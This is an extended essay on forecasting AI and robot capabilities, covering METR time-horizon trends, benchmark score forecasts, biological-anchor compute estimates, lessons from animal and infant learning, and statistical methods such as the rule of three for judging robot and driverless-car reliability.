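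METR's task suite mainly lacks long tasks. It has none over 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that it rated at eight hours or more. The other lengths are estimates, and METR calculates that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. With errors this large, the longest estimates are likely to be too high, which inflates the measured horizons of the best models. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

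*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a new round of METR's measurements on 20 November 2026. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

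The three trends predicted about 49, 24 and 14 hours for Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. A 40-hour working week is between the two highest predictions, so the trend since 2019, which predicted 14 hours, seems to have been too slow. This check is rough because "about a week" is imprecise and METR had changed the tasks.

Models did poorly, however, on the update's open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, which may explain why models did worse on these tasks. An inspector can check whether a dish is clean, but a household may never learn whether its shopping agent could have got a better deal. The time horizon for tasks with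 automatic checks could therefore keep doubling without showing much about how well an agent would wash dishes or shop.

### Predicting benchmark scores from release dates

Pimpale and colleagues used release dates to forecast scores on particular benchmarks. Their six methods combine two inputs with three routes to the score. The input was either training compute or the release date. One route fitted a sigmoid directly from the input to the benchmark score. The other two first predicted a measure of general ability and then converted it into a score:

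ability = c · input + d

score = σ(e · ability + f)

One measure of ability was an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. The other, PC-1, is the single number that best summarises a model's results across many benchmarks. Forecasting through such a measure can help because it draws on more data than a single benchmark does.

The researchers backtested the methods on 38 models and six language benchmarks. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, for the best models.

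| Route | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

With both measures of general ability, forecasts based on release date were more accurate than those based on compute, perhaps because release date also reflects better training methods. PC-1 gave the smallest error, but Pimpale and colleagues used Elo for their forecasts because nearly all leading models had public Elo ratings. Some test periods were as short as two months, as they acknowledge, so the backtest is weak evidence about forecasts nearly a year ahead.

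The forecasts mentioned earlier were that carefully tuned agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026 and reach 90% around March, with a 95% interval for the latter date of October 2025 to September 2027. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% in February, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April. The 87% forecast was therefore probably several points too high, while the date for 90% was nearly right. We can't use these scores to check the 54% forecast for a simple set-up.

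The benchmark turned out to be a poor measure of ability at this level. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of its 500 problems, all ones that models often failed. It found that at least 59% of the audited problems had tests that reject some correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so an agent that fixed every bug properly could still score well below 100%, the ceiling that Pimpale and colleagues had assumed. A score of 93.9% may partly reflect familiarity with the expected answers, and a forecast can come close to the reported score even if that score overstates what agents can do.

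Their forecast for RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, was much less certain. They expected agents to match the expert baseline around December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. METR's March analysis suggests this happened early. On four of the benchmark's problems, at least 86% of Opus 4.6's attempts reached the average score of people who had worked for about eight hours. The comparison is approximate because the measures differ, but a result ten months early is still well inside an interval of nearly eight years.

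### What a trend over time combines

Because a release date is a proxy for compute, spending, data and research ideas, a trend over time holds only while their combined effect continues at the same rate. Suppose, for illustration, that more compute accounts for half of the doublings in the 131-day trend. If compute stopped growing and everything else continued, the doubling time would rise to 262 days, and the forecast for November 2026 would fall from 37 hours to 14.

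Researchers disagree about what has driven recent progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on the company's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in research, though METR called that figure very uncertain.

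Infobae reports METR's warnings that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggesting that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

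Both explanations fit the scores so far, but they lead to different forecasts. If the trend comes from AI assistance, better models could speed up the work on their successors and make the trend steeper. If it comes from spending, the trend will slow when companies can no longer raise their budgets as fast.

Release dates can also become a less reliable guide to which models exist. The Indian Express describes three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 and hadn't released. It also reports that Anthropic's chief executive called for a voluntary slowdown and that several rival companies supported him. If developers held back their best models for longer, progress plotted by release date would look slower even if research continued at the same pace.

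A trend for household robots would depend on factors such as the price of grippers and the number of people paid to record demonstrations. There is no reason to expect these to change at the same rate as the computing budgets behind language models, so a forecaster can't apply METR's doubling time to robots without arguing why it should hold for them.

### Expert forecasts and real work

Experts can take such causes into account, but their forecasts of time horizons have been both too high and too low. On 14 January, a researcher who later joined METR published forecasts for 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Within weeks, she called her software engineering forecasts "much too conservative".

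Judged by real work, the original AI 2027 scenario, published in 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, overestimated the length of software tasks agents could complete by a factor of more than 100. It projected that agents would complete tasks of several months by late 2026. Naam compares this with internal data from Google and OpenAI. Agents succeeded 80% of the time on real tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates that convert general capability scores into METR's time horizons were 41 times as high for Google and 33 times as high for OpenAI, or roughly six and nine hours.

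Part of this gap comes from how task length is measured. Naam cites an estimate that specialists inside a company may finish a job up to ten times faster than the general programmers whose times set METR's task lengths. That would still leave a factor of three or four, which could reflect the messiness of real requests.

Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend. This is harder to interpret because employees choose what to delegate. If they give better models harder and vaguer jobs, the measured horizon can stay flat while capability improves. Repeating a fixed set of real tasks with each new model would separate changes in capability from changes in what employees delegate.

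Experts who expect growth to speed up have little data on how quickly it will do so. METR's note on limitations describes a model from the AI Futures Project in which each doubling of the horizon can be easier or harder than the last. Changing how much easier or harder can move the model's forecast for the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

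## Using animal and human learning as a guide

Forecasters often compare AI agents with people because people learn to load dishwashers and haggle over bicycles within a few decades of ordinary experience. They use the comparison to estimate how much computation or experience an agent will need, and to predict the shape of its learning curve and which skills it will learn late. Evidence that the comparison works for one of these purposes provides little support for using it for the others. For example, an agent could improve in sudden steps, as many animals do, and still need a million times as much practice.

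### The computation in a lifetime and in evolution

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" model with the methods of 2020. She defined a transformative model as one that would affect the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Each estimate starts from a biological quantity, which she calls an anchor.

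The lifetime anchor is the computation in one person's brain from birth to the age of about 32, or a billion seconds. Cotra assumes that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second:

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations

The evolution anchor counts the computation in all the brains that led to ours. Neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 10¹⁶ seconds. She assumes that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs some 10⁴ operations per second, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Together they performed 10²⁵ operations per second:

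10²⁵ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ operations

One reason to choose worms is that, by the same figures, they collectively perform slightly more operations per second than today's seven billion people.

The two anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, and Cotra put little weight on either. Most of her forecast rests on a formula for training a neural network about as powerful as a brain:

computation = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8

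F is the number of operations the model performs for each second of experience, and P is its number of parameters. H is the effective horizon, or how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. With her central values of 10¹⁶ for F and 3 × 10¹⁴ for P, a horizon of one second gives about 6 × 10³⁰ operations, and a horizon of one year gives 2 × 10³⁸.

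The table shows her median estimates, with the weights that Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, lists in its summary of the report.

| Anchor | Median estimate (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³¹ | 15% |
| Neural network, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of hours to years | 10³⁸ | 20% |
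| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. She suspected that a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution selected for that ability over generations lasting months or years, so training a model to have it might require a similarly long horizon. But many useful jobs wouldn't need that ability. For example, she thought short-horizon models could probably do repetitive, dexterous factory work and a personal assistant's routine shopping. The anchors therefore give no reason to expect either our shopping agent or our dishwasher robot to come first.

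### The objection that brains and computers work differently

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejects this approach entirely. He points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy too differently for the comparison to be informative. He argues that they also use computation differently, and that forecasters miss this only because they don't know how either a brain or a future AI system turns computation into intelligence.

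Yudkowsky's historical example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second. Moravec predicted supercomputers of that power, and with them human-level AI, by about 2010. Supercomputers reached that power in 2008 without producing human-level AI. Yudkowsky argues that Moravec's forecast left out knowledge. The computation needed depends on how well researchers understand what they are building, and we can't predict from biology how fast that understanding will grow.

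The comparison with watts is weaker than it looks. AI systems have improved fairly regularly as developers trained them with more computation, as scaling laws describe. There is no comparable law for electricity, except through the computation it powers. Epoch AI also suggests reading the estimate as a soft upper bound, because if a brute-force method would work by a certain date, researchers may well find a more efficient one before then.

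A bound of this kind holds only if the brute-force method works, which Yudkowsky doubted. He suspected that a brain-sized version of OpenAI's GPT design would stall not far beyond GPT-3. Later models have gone well past GPT-3, but they also rely on RL and other additions, so their progress doesn't show whether he was wrong about the original design. Even the evolution anchor isn't a safe upper bound, because it counts only what happened inside nervous systems, and evolution also involved bodies, weather, prey and rivals. A developer who wanted to repeat the process would have to simulate these or pay for real ones, and they matter most for physical and social skills.

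Six years later, the approach had done better than Yudkowsky expected, but the forecast itself had not. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, notes that no new paradigm had replaced deep learning and that the scaling laws had mostly held. However, he considers Cotra's median date of around 2050 no longer plausible. Her largest error was in her estimate of algorithmic progress, which had nothing to do with biology. Based mainly on one study of image classifiers, she had assumed that better algorithms would make computation about 30% more effective each year, but the later estimate was about 200%. Including growth in hardware and spending, effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

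Over ten years, the difference between 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold annual growth compounds to a factor of about 54,000. Getting from the lifetime anchor to the evolution anchor takes 31 years at the slower rate and about 17 at the faster one. Alexander cites a recalculation of a later version of the model that corrects the growth rates and moves its date to 2030. He also finds that dropping every anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. So the biological part of the forecast mattered less than an ordinary extrapolation, and Yudkowsky was right that the growth of knowledge was the weak point.

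### What passing the lifetime figure shows

By 2022, Google had trained its language model PaLM with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, according to Epoch AI, which is more than twice the raw lifetime figure. PaLM couldn't do everything a 32-year-old can, so a lifetime's worth of computation wasn't enough with the methods of the time. This doesn't refute the lifetime anchor as Cotra used it. She had multiplied the raw figure by about 1,000, partly because babies may be born with expectations about faces, objects and language that a model has to learn. She then raised the estimate again, to 10²⁸, because companies would probably have built a transformative model already if much less were enough.

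The adjustments make the anchor more plausible but harder to test. Cotra gave her lifetime estimate a long tail of larger values, so a model that used 10²⁸ operations without becoming transformative would shift the probabilities but not refute the estimate.

The amount of experience people need to learn a skill is also an imprecise guide to how much a machine will need. By Cotra's count, GPT-3 read about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and OpenAI's system for the game Dota 2 played for about 200 lifetimes, while professional players need a few years of practice. Robots are now trained on amounts closer to human experience. The EgoScale robot's model learned from about as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake, but the robot still scored well below the maximum across its five manual tasks. A four-year-old might not do much better with a syringe, but she has also learned to talk,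 run and get dressed in that time. She also chose what to touch and felt the result, whereas the robot's model learned mostly from video of other people using their hands.

### Smooth averages and sudden learners

Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam (2004), in *The Learning Curve*, re-examined the records of individual pigeons, rats, rabbits and mice in several standard experiments. In many of these records, the animal's performance rose abruptly from the untrained level to the trained one, often in something close to a single step. The learning curve usually shown in textbooks, which rises smoothly and gradually levels off, came from averaging animals that had made the jump at different times.

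In a hypothetical example, each of five animals responds correctly 10% of the time until it learns the task and 90% of the time afterwards.

| Trial | Animal 1 | Animal 2 | Animal 3 | Animal 4 | Animal 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 26% |
| 20 | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 42% |
| 40 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% | 58% |
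| 80 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% | 74% |
| 160 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

At these trials, the average rises by 16 points with each doubling of practice. A forecaster would see a perfect log-linear line, even though no animal improves gradually. At trial 40 the average is 58%, but every animal is at either 10% or 90%. The average shows how many animals have learned the task, but almost nothing about how close the others are to learning it. Extending the line to trial 320 gives 106%, because the line doesn't account for the fact that every animal has learned the task by then.

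A sudden change in behaviour doesn't prove that the brain changed just as suddenly. Gallistel and colleagues suggest that an animal may gather evidence gradually and start responding once the evidence passes a threshold. The dispute over emergent abilities is similar, because a steady change in a language model can look like a jump under a strict measure.

For agents, the effect of averaging depends on what the developer averages over. Repeated training runs are like the five animals, and so are the robots in the earlier example, which each had to discover how to open a stiff latch. But if a fleet of robots runs the same policy and an update teaches that policy to open the latch, every robot improves on the same day, and the fleet's average jumps too.

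### The law of practice

Averaging can also change which formula fits best. Psychologists long believed that the time people take to do a task falls as a power law of practice. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000), in *The Power Law Repealed*, fitted curves to 7,910 learning series from 475 people in 24 experiments. An exponential fitted better than a power law in every set of unaveraged data, and averaging biased the results towards the power law.

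A simple case shows why. Suppose each person's remaining room for improvement shrinks exponentially, as e^(−kt) after t trials, and that the learning rate k differs between people. If the rates themselves follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/τ, the group's average is

average of e^(−kt) = τ/(τ + t) = 1/(1 + t/τ)

This is a power law for large t, though no individual in the group follows one. When t is nine times τ, the group still has 10% of its improvement left, almost all of it among slow learners, while a person who learns at the average rate has about 0.01% left.

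The same mathematics appears in Novikov's model of learning curves, where a few common situations and many rare ones together produce a power law. A robot's average performance over 20 kitchens could therefore keep rising slowly long after the robot has finished learning in 15 of them. A developer who plots each kitchen separately will see where further training can help. Heathcote and colleagues studied how quickly people responded in laboratory tasks, so their work isn't evidence that a robot's error in one kitchen will fall exponentially.

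### Mice in a maze

An animal's learning speed can vary enormously with the task. In *Mice in a Labyrinth*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) let mice explore a maze of branching corridors with water at one of its 64 end points. The mice learned the long series of correct choices after about ten rewards. The researchers estimated that this was about 1,000 times faster than mice learn in common laboratory tasks with two options. Many of the mice improved suddenly, from one minute to the next.

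How fast mice learn depends on the task, so the slow experiments don't show that mice are poor learners. A maze of tunnels probably suits the way mice already explore, and simple local rules about turning explained most of their searching. A single figure for how fast a mouse learns is therefore a poor standard for judging an artificial agent. Learning speed differed by a factor of 1,000 between two kinds of experiment on the same species, which is as large as the first adjustment Cotra made to her lifetime anchor.

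### What people know before they start

*A Critique of Pure Learning* (Zador, 2019) argues that animals owe much of their ability to innate structure rather than to clever learning. The genome can't list every neural connection, so it must hold compact rules for wiring the brain. By Cotra's figures, the human genome contains about 750 megabytes and the brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses. Storing a single bit for each synapse would take about 17,000 times the genome's capacity.

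If evolution's contribution is that compact, a model might need far fewer trainable parameters than a brain has synapses, which is the idea behind Cotra's genome anchor. But a compact set of rules can still be very hard to find. If the anchor were right, training a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game about as quickly as a person would have cost only a little over two million dollars in 2020. Researchers had tried to build such models and hadn't succeeded, which Cotra counted as substantial evidence against the anchor.

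People also bring a lifetime of learned knowledge to a new task. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, redrew a simple game so that its ladders, enemies and other objects no longer looked familiar, but kept the rules the same. People finished the original in about two minutes but took more than 20 when enough of the familiar cues were gone. Most of their apparent talent for learning the game came from already knowing what its objects were likely to do.

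Anyone comparing learning speeds has to state what each learner already knows. A professional Dota 2 player had years of experience with screens, enemies and maps before playing a first match, while OpenAI's system started with none. Agents built on language models fall in between because they have been trained on a great deal of text about things like ladders and enemies. The amount of practice that agents needed to learn games from scratch is therefore a poor guide to how much language-model agents will need.

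### Infants on slopes

In *Learning in the Development of Infant Locomotion*, Adolph (1997) followed infants as they learned to crawl and then to walk, and tested them on slopes of varying steepness. New crawlers went headfirst down slopes that were far too steep, and an experimenter had to catch them. After weeks of crawling, they judged accurately which slopes were safe. When the same infants began to walk, they once more went over the edge of steep slopes, and they needed weeks of walking to regain their caution.

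The infants had apparently learned what they could manage on hands and knees, rather than that steep slopes are dangerous, which would have helped them in either posture. Similarly, a robot that has learned to handle wine glasses safely with one gripper may break them with another, even if its cameras and kitchen stay the same. A forecast based on the old gripper's results should allow for that. But infants can't practise crawling and walking in parallel, whereas a developer can train one policy on recordings from many different bodies at once, so robots needn't repeat the infants' pattern.

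Infants also practise far more than a robot usually can. *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (Adolph et al., 2012) found that toddlers took about 2,400 steps and fell 17 times in an average hour of free play, which comes to about 14,000 steps and 100 falls in six hours. Toddlers are light, soft and close to the ground, and can recover from most falls within seconds. An adult-sized robot that fell 100 times a day would lose much of its practice time to repairs.

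### Testing an idea taken from childhood

In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) tested whether richer experience, closer to a child's, helps an agent apply what it knows to new combinations. Their simulated agent learned to lift ten objects and to put three of them on a bed. The researchers then asked it to put the other seven there, which it had never done.

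Hill and colleagues found that their agent succeeded 40% of the time when it saw a flat grid from above and 63% of the time when it saw a three-dimensional room from a first-person view. When they gave the agent in the flat grid a limited view centred on itself, its success rate rose to 60%, so most of the gain came from the perspective rather than the realism of the room. More varied training also helped. Agents that learned to follow instructions such as "find something that is not a box" with six different words got 40% of new cases right, compared with 78% for agents trained on 100 words.

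The study is old by the field's standards, and its agents were tiny. Lifting was also much easier than in a real kitchen because an object's shape hardly affected it. The study is still a good model for using the analogy with human learning. The researchers started with a fact about children, turned it into a change they could make to an agent, and measured the result, which was valid whether or not the analogy held.

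### Learning from others

Children avoid a lot of trial and error by watching other people. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On physical problems, such as tracking a hidden reward or using a tool, the children and chimpanzees did about equally well. On social problems, such as following a pointing gesture or copying a solution, the children succeeded roughly twice as often as either kind of ape.

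The gap may be partly an artefact, because a human experimenter tested all the subjects and only the children were interacting with their own species. Even so, equal skill with objects didn't guarantee equal skill with people. A forecaster should therefore be wary of using a robot's success with dishes to predict how well it will follow a resident's gestures.

Researchers have tried to give artificial agents similar abilities. *The SocialAI School* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2023) describes an RL agent that learned to navigate among expert agents. It also had to predict what it would observe next, and it learned to imitate the experts in places where exploring alone rarely led to a reward. In a larger project, agents in complex three-dimensional worlds copied an expert within a single episode, without further changes to their parameters. Another group rewarded agents for attending to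 the same things as their partners (joint attention), which helped them learn from experts.

Kovač and colleagues argue that this research mostly studies how groups of agents invent conventions, whereas a child has to join a culture that already exists. They built small simulated worlds based on experiments with children. In some, an agent must work out what another character is pointing at. In others, it swaps roles with a partner or gets help that is gradually withdrawn. The other characters follow scripts, which makes the tests repeatable but much simpler than a real marketplace.

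When an agent learns socially, how fast it improves depends on whom it can learn from. A shopping agent that can learn by watching skilled negotiators may improve quickly in a market full of them and slowly in a market without any. The number of negotiations it has practiced would be a poor predictor of its skill in either market.

### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* also contains his best-known observation. Computers could already play board games and do well on intelligence tests, he noted, but they couldn't match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. His explanation for what people now call Moravec's paradox can be set out as an argument:

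1. Evolution has refined perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, and abstract reasoning for a very short time.
2. The longer evolution has refined a skill, the harder it is for engineers to reproduce.
3. Machines will therefore match people at abstract reasoning before they match them at perception and movement.

People find the conclusion surprising because their oldest skills take no conscious effort, so they underestimate how complex those skills are.

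Recent results broadly fit the conclusion. For example, METR gave a far shorter time horizon for making coffee than the horizons for software. The difficulty that precision added in the peg-insertion experiments also fits, since a person pushes a peg into a tight hole without much thought.

The second premise, that skills which evolved earlier are harder for machines, is much weaker. Vision is much older than language, but computers became good at recognising objects in photographs years before they could hold a sensible conversation. Walking is far older than unscrewing bottle caps, but robots learned to walk sooner. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues trained a four-legged robot entirely in simulation, and it then walked through mud, snow and rubble.

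The availability of data and the accuracy of simulators explain these exceptions better. The internet supplied vast amounts of text and photographs, and simulators model the contact between legs and the ground well enough for robots to practise walking in them. Nobody had comparable recordings of what hands feel when they grip a wet plate, and simulators model that kind of contact less well. These differences could also explain why dexterous robots arrived late, so their lateness alone can't show that evolution is the reason.

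Examples of the paradox, such as chess and walking, may also be misleading because people choose them after the fact. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as reading printed digits, or hard for both, such as predicting next year's share prices, and these don't seem paradoxical. To test the claim properly, a researcher would have to choose a broad list of tasks in advance, estimate the evolutionary ages of the skills involved, and compare those ages with the dates when machines mastered the tasks.

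The two explanations lead to different forecasts for the dishwasher robot. If dexterity is hard because evolution had so long to refine it, it could remain difficult even after developers collect far more data. If it is hard because robots lack data, they should improve as the recordings accumulate. The steady gains from more data in the Xiaomi and EgoScale experiments support the second explanation, at least for tasks that tolerate small errors. I would therefore not use the paradox to predict that robots will stay clumsy for decades.

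### Which comparisons constrain a forecast

The effect of averaging is the firmest constraint on forecasts because it follows from arithmetic. It applies to robots and language models as much as to pigeons, and a forecaster can check for it by plotting each run, task or kitchen separately.

How well people can operate a robot also suggests a limit on its performance, more directly than comparisons with the human brain do. In many projects, a person demonstrates a task by operating the robot remotely. If the operator can load the dishwasher using only the robot's cameras and grippers, the hardware is good enough and the policy has to improve. If skilled operators keep dropping the glasses, it is doubtful that more demonstrations will bring 95% success, though a policy with faster reactions might still do better than the operators.

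The lifetime and evolution anchors are much looser. Better methods could need less computation than either anchor suggests, and the task could also need more. The anchors can help a forecaster spot an estimate that is wildly out of scale, but not tell whether a robot will be ready in 2028 or 2035.

The infants on slopes, the apes' difficulty with social tasks and the supposed order of skills are best used as sources of hypotheses. Some of these hypotheses are easy to test. For example, a developer who suspects that a robot's care with wine glasses depends on its gripper can fit a different gripper and count how many glasses it breaks.

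## Forecasting reliability outside the laboratory

A developer who fits a robot with a new gripper and counts the glasses it breaks will mostly learn about common failures. A short test will probably miss rare failures, which matter more to whether a household can leave the robot alone in the kitchen.

Extrapolating a robot's rising average success rate doesn't show when it will be safe to deploy. A cup left upside down and a knife dropped beside a toddler each count as one failure, so a robot that succeeds on 99.9% of loads of dishes can be more dangerous than one that succeeds on 99%. The average also rises fastest while developers are fixing common problems, which aren't necessarily the dangerous ones.

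One serious failure can end a programme even if its average performance is still improving. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, give two examples. An Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes.

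### The rule of three

Suppose a robot fails on each load with the same probability p, whatever happened on earlier loads. The chance that it completes n loads without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a flawless run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

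p ≈ 3/n

If a robot loads ten dishwashers without a mistake, its failure rate could still be as high as 30% according to the rule of three, a statistical approximation of the 95% upper confidence limit. The exact formula gives 26%. A robot that fails on a quarter of its loads would still complete ten flawless loads, enough for an impressive video, about 6% of the time.

Showing a success rate of 99% takes 300 loads without a failure, 99.9% takes 3,000 and 99.99% takes 30,000. At ten minutes a load, the last test would take one robot 208 days of continuous work. A single failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, which makes the test more than 50% longer.

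The bound also assumes that the developer reports every test. Suppose a developer gives 300 loads each to 20 versions of a policy, all of which fail 1% of the time. Each version has about a 5% chance of a flawless run, so there is a 64% chance that at least one will seem to pass.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars. They used the American death rate, which *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives as 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need more than 12 years to cover it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone couldn't show that the cars were safe before companies released them to the public.

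Ten years later, one company, Alphabet's Waymo, has driven about that far, but it did so by carrying passengers. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts the growth at about 50 million miles a quarter, so Waymo probably passed 275 million in July.

That total doesn't settle the question about deaths. The estimate of 275 million miles assumes no deaths, and one fatal crash would raise it to 435 million. Waymo's published table combines deaths with serious injuries, and the national death rate covers many kinds of road where Waymo rarely or never drives.

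Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so the evidence about them is much stronger. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. With three crashes, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 7.75 divided by the number of miles driven, or 0.029 per million miles. That is about a seventh of the human rate of 0.21.

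### Failures nobody has seen yet

Some robots have a great many possible faults, each of them rare. Suppose a dishwasher robot has 1,000 possible faults, each of which spoils one load in 100,000. Together they spoil about 1% of loads. After 1,000 loads, the developer will have seen about ten of these faults. Fixing all ten lowers the failure rate only from 1% to 0.99%. Seeing half of the faults would take about 69,000 loads, or 16 months of nonstop work for one robot.

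The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives a rough idea of how much is still unseen. If a tester has recorded N failures, and N₁ kinds of failure have appeared exactly once, then

chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ N₁/N

For example, a robot might fail on 40 of 1,000 loads in the following ways.

| Kind of failure | Times seen |
|---|---|
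| Wet glass slipped | 14 |
| Fork caught in the rack | 9 |
| Pan lid mistaken for a plate | 5 |
| Door not fully open | 2 |
| Bowl blocked the spray arm | 2 |
| Eight other kinds | 1 each |

Eight of the 40 failures were the only one of their kind, so the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is about 8/40, or 20%. This is because, if we picked one of the 40 at random and treated it as the next failure, there would be an 8 in 40 chance that none of the other 39 was of the same kind.

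Since the robot fails on 4% of loads, it should fail in a new way on about 0.8% of all loads. Even if the developer fixed all 13 known kinds of failure, the success rate would rise only to about 99.2%. A forecast that the next update will raise it to 99.9% would be hard to defend.

The estimate is rough, because another 1,000 loads might easily have produced five or twelve one-off failures. It also depends on how the tester sorts the failures, since counting wet wine glasses and wet tumblers separately could change N₁. It does not measure how harmful the unseen failures will be.

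Its most serious limitation is that it assumes the next load will come from the same conditions as the earlier ones. If the first 1,000 loads came from homes without children, they are a poor guide to homes with toddlers. A software update can create the same problem. It might stop wet glasses from slipping by gripping harder but then crack thin ones, which the developer could not have predicted from the table.

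Estimates based on mileage have the same limitation. In an exchange quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), the safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out that Kalra and Paddock assume that neither the car nor the way people use it changes. But Waymo updates its software and keeps expanding to new places. Its past mileage is good evidence about the next version only if updates rarely make the cars worse, which seems plausible but can't be inferred from the total mileage.

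### Simulated loads and worn grippers

A developer who can't run enough real trials can run millions of simulated ones. Three million flawless simulated loads would put the upper bound on the failure rate at one in a million, but only for failures that the simulator can produce. Suppose 1% of real loads involve something the simulator leaves out, such as a greasy plate, and the robot fails on half of those. Its real failure rate is then at least 0.5%, however many simulated loads it completes.

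Once developers have seen a greasy plate cause trouble for a robot, they can add it to the simulator. Simulation is therefore useful for checking that an update hasn't brought back an old failure, but poor at finding new ones. The problem is worse for robots than for software agents because, as Chen and colleagues note, a computer gives an agent structured information and direct feedback, which open-ended physical work doesn't fully provide.

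Even real trials can mislead if they end before the hardware wears out. Suppose a gripper's pads lose their hold after 5,000 grasps. At ten items a load, they would last 500 loads, or about 16 months in a home that runs the dishwasher once a day. A 300-load test on a new robot would end well before the pads wore out. The rule of three can't correct for this wear because it assumes a constant failure rate.

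### Remote human help

Driverless cars can request help from people, so their safety record depends partly on how well those people do their jobs. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) describes what happened when much of San Francisco lost power on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person that it's safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests piled up faster than staff could answer them, and stationary cars blocked intersections.

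Waymo said that the procedure had worked in smaller outages. A test with a few cars wouldn't have revealed the problem, because someone would always have been free to answer. For example, if 1,000 robots each need two minutes of help once an hour, about 33 helpers are busy at any time. If a power cut makes every robot need that help every five minutes, the company needs 400 helpers.

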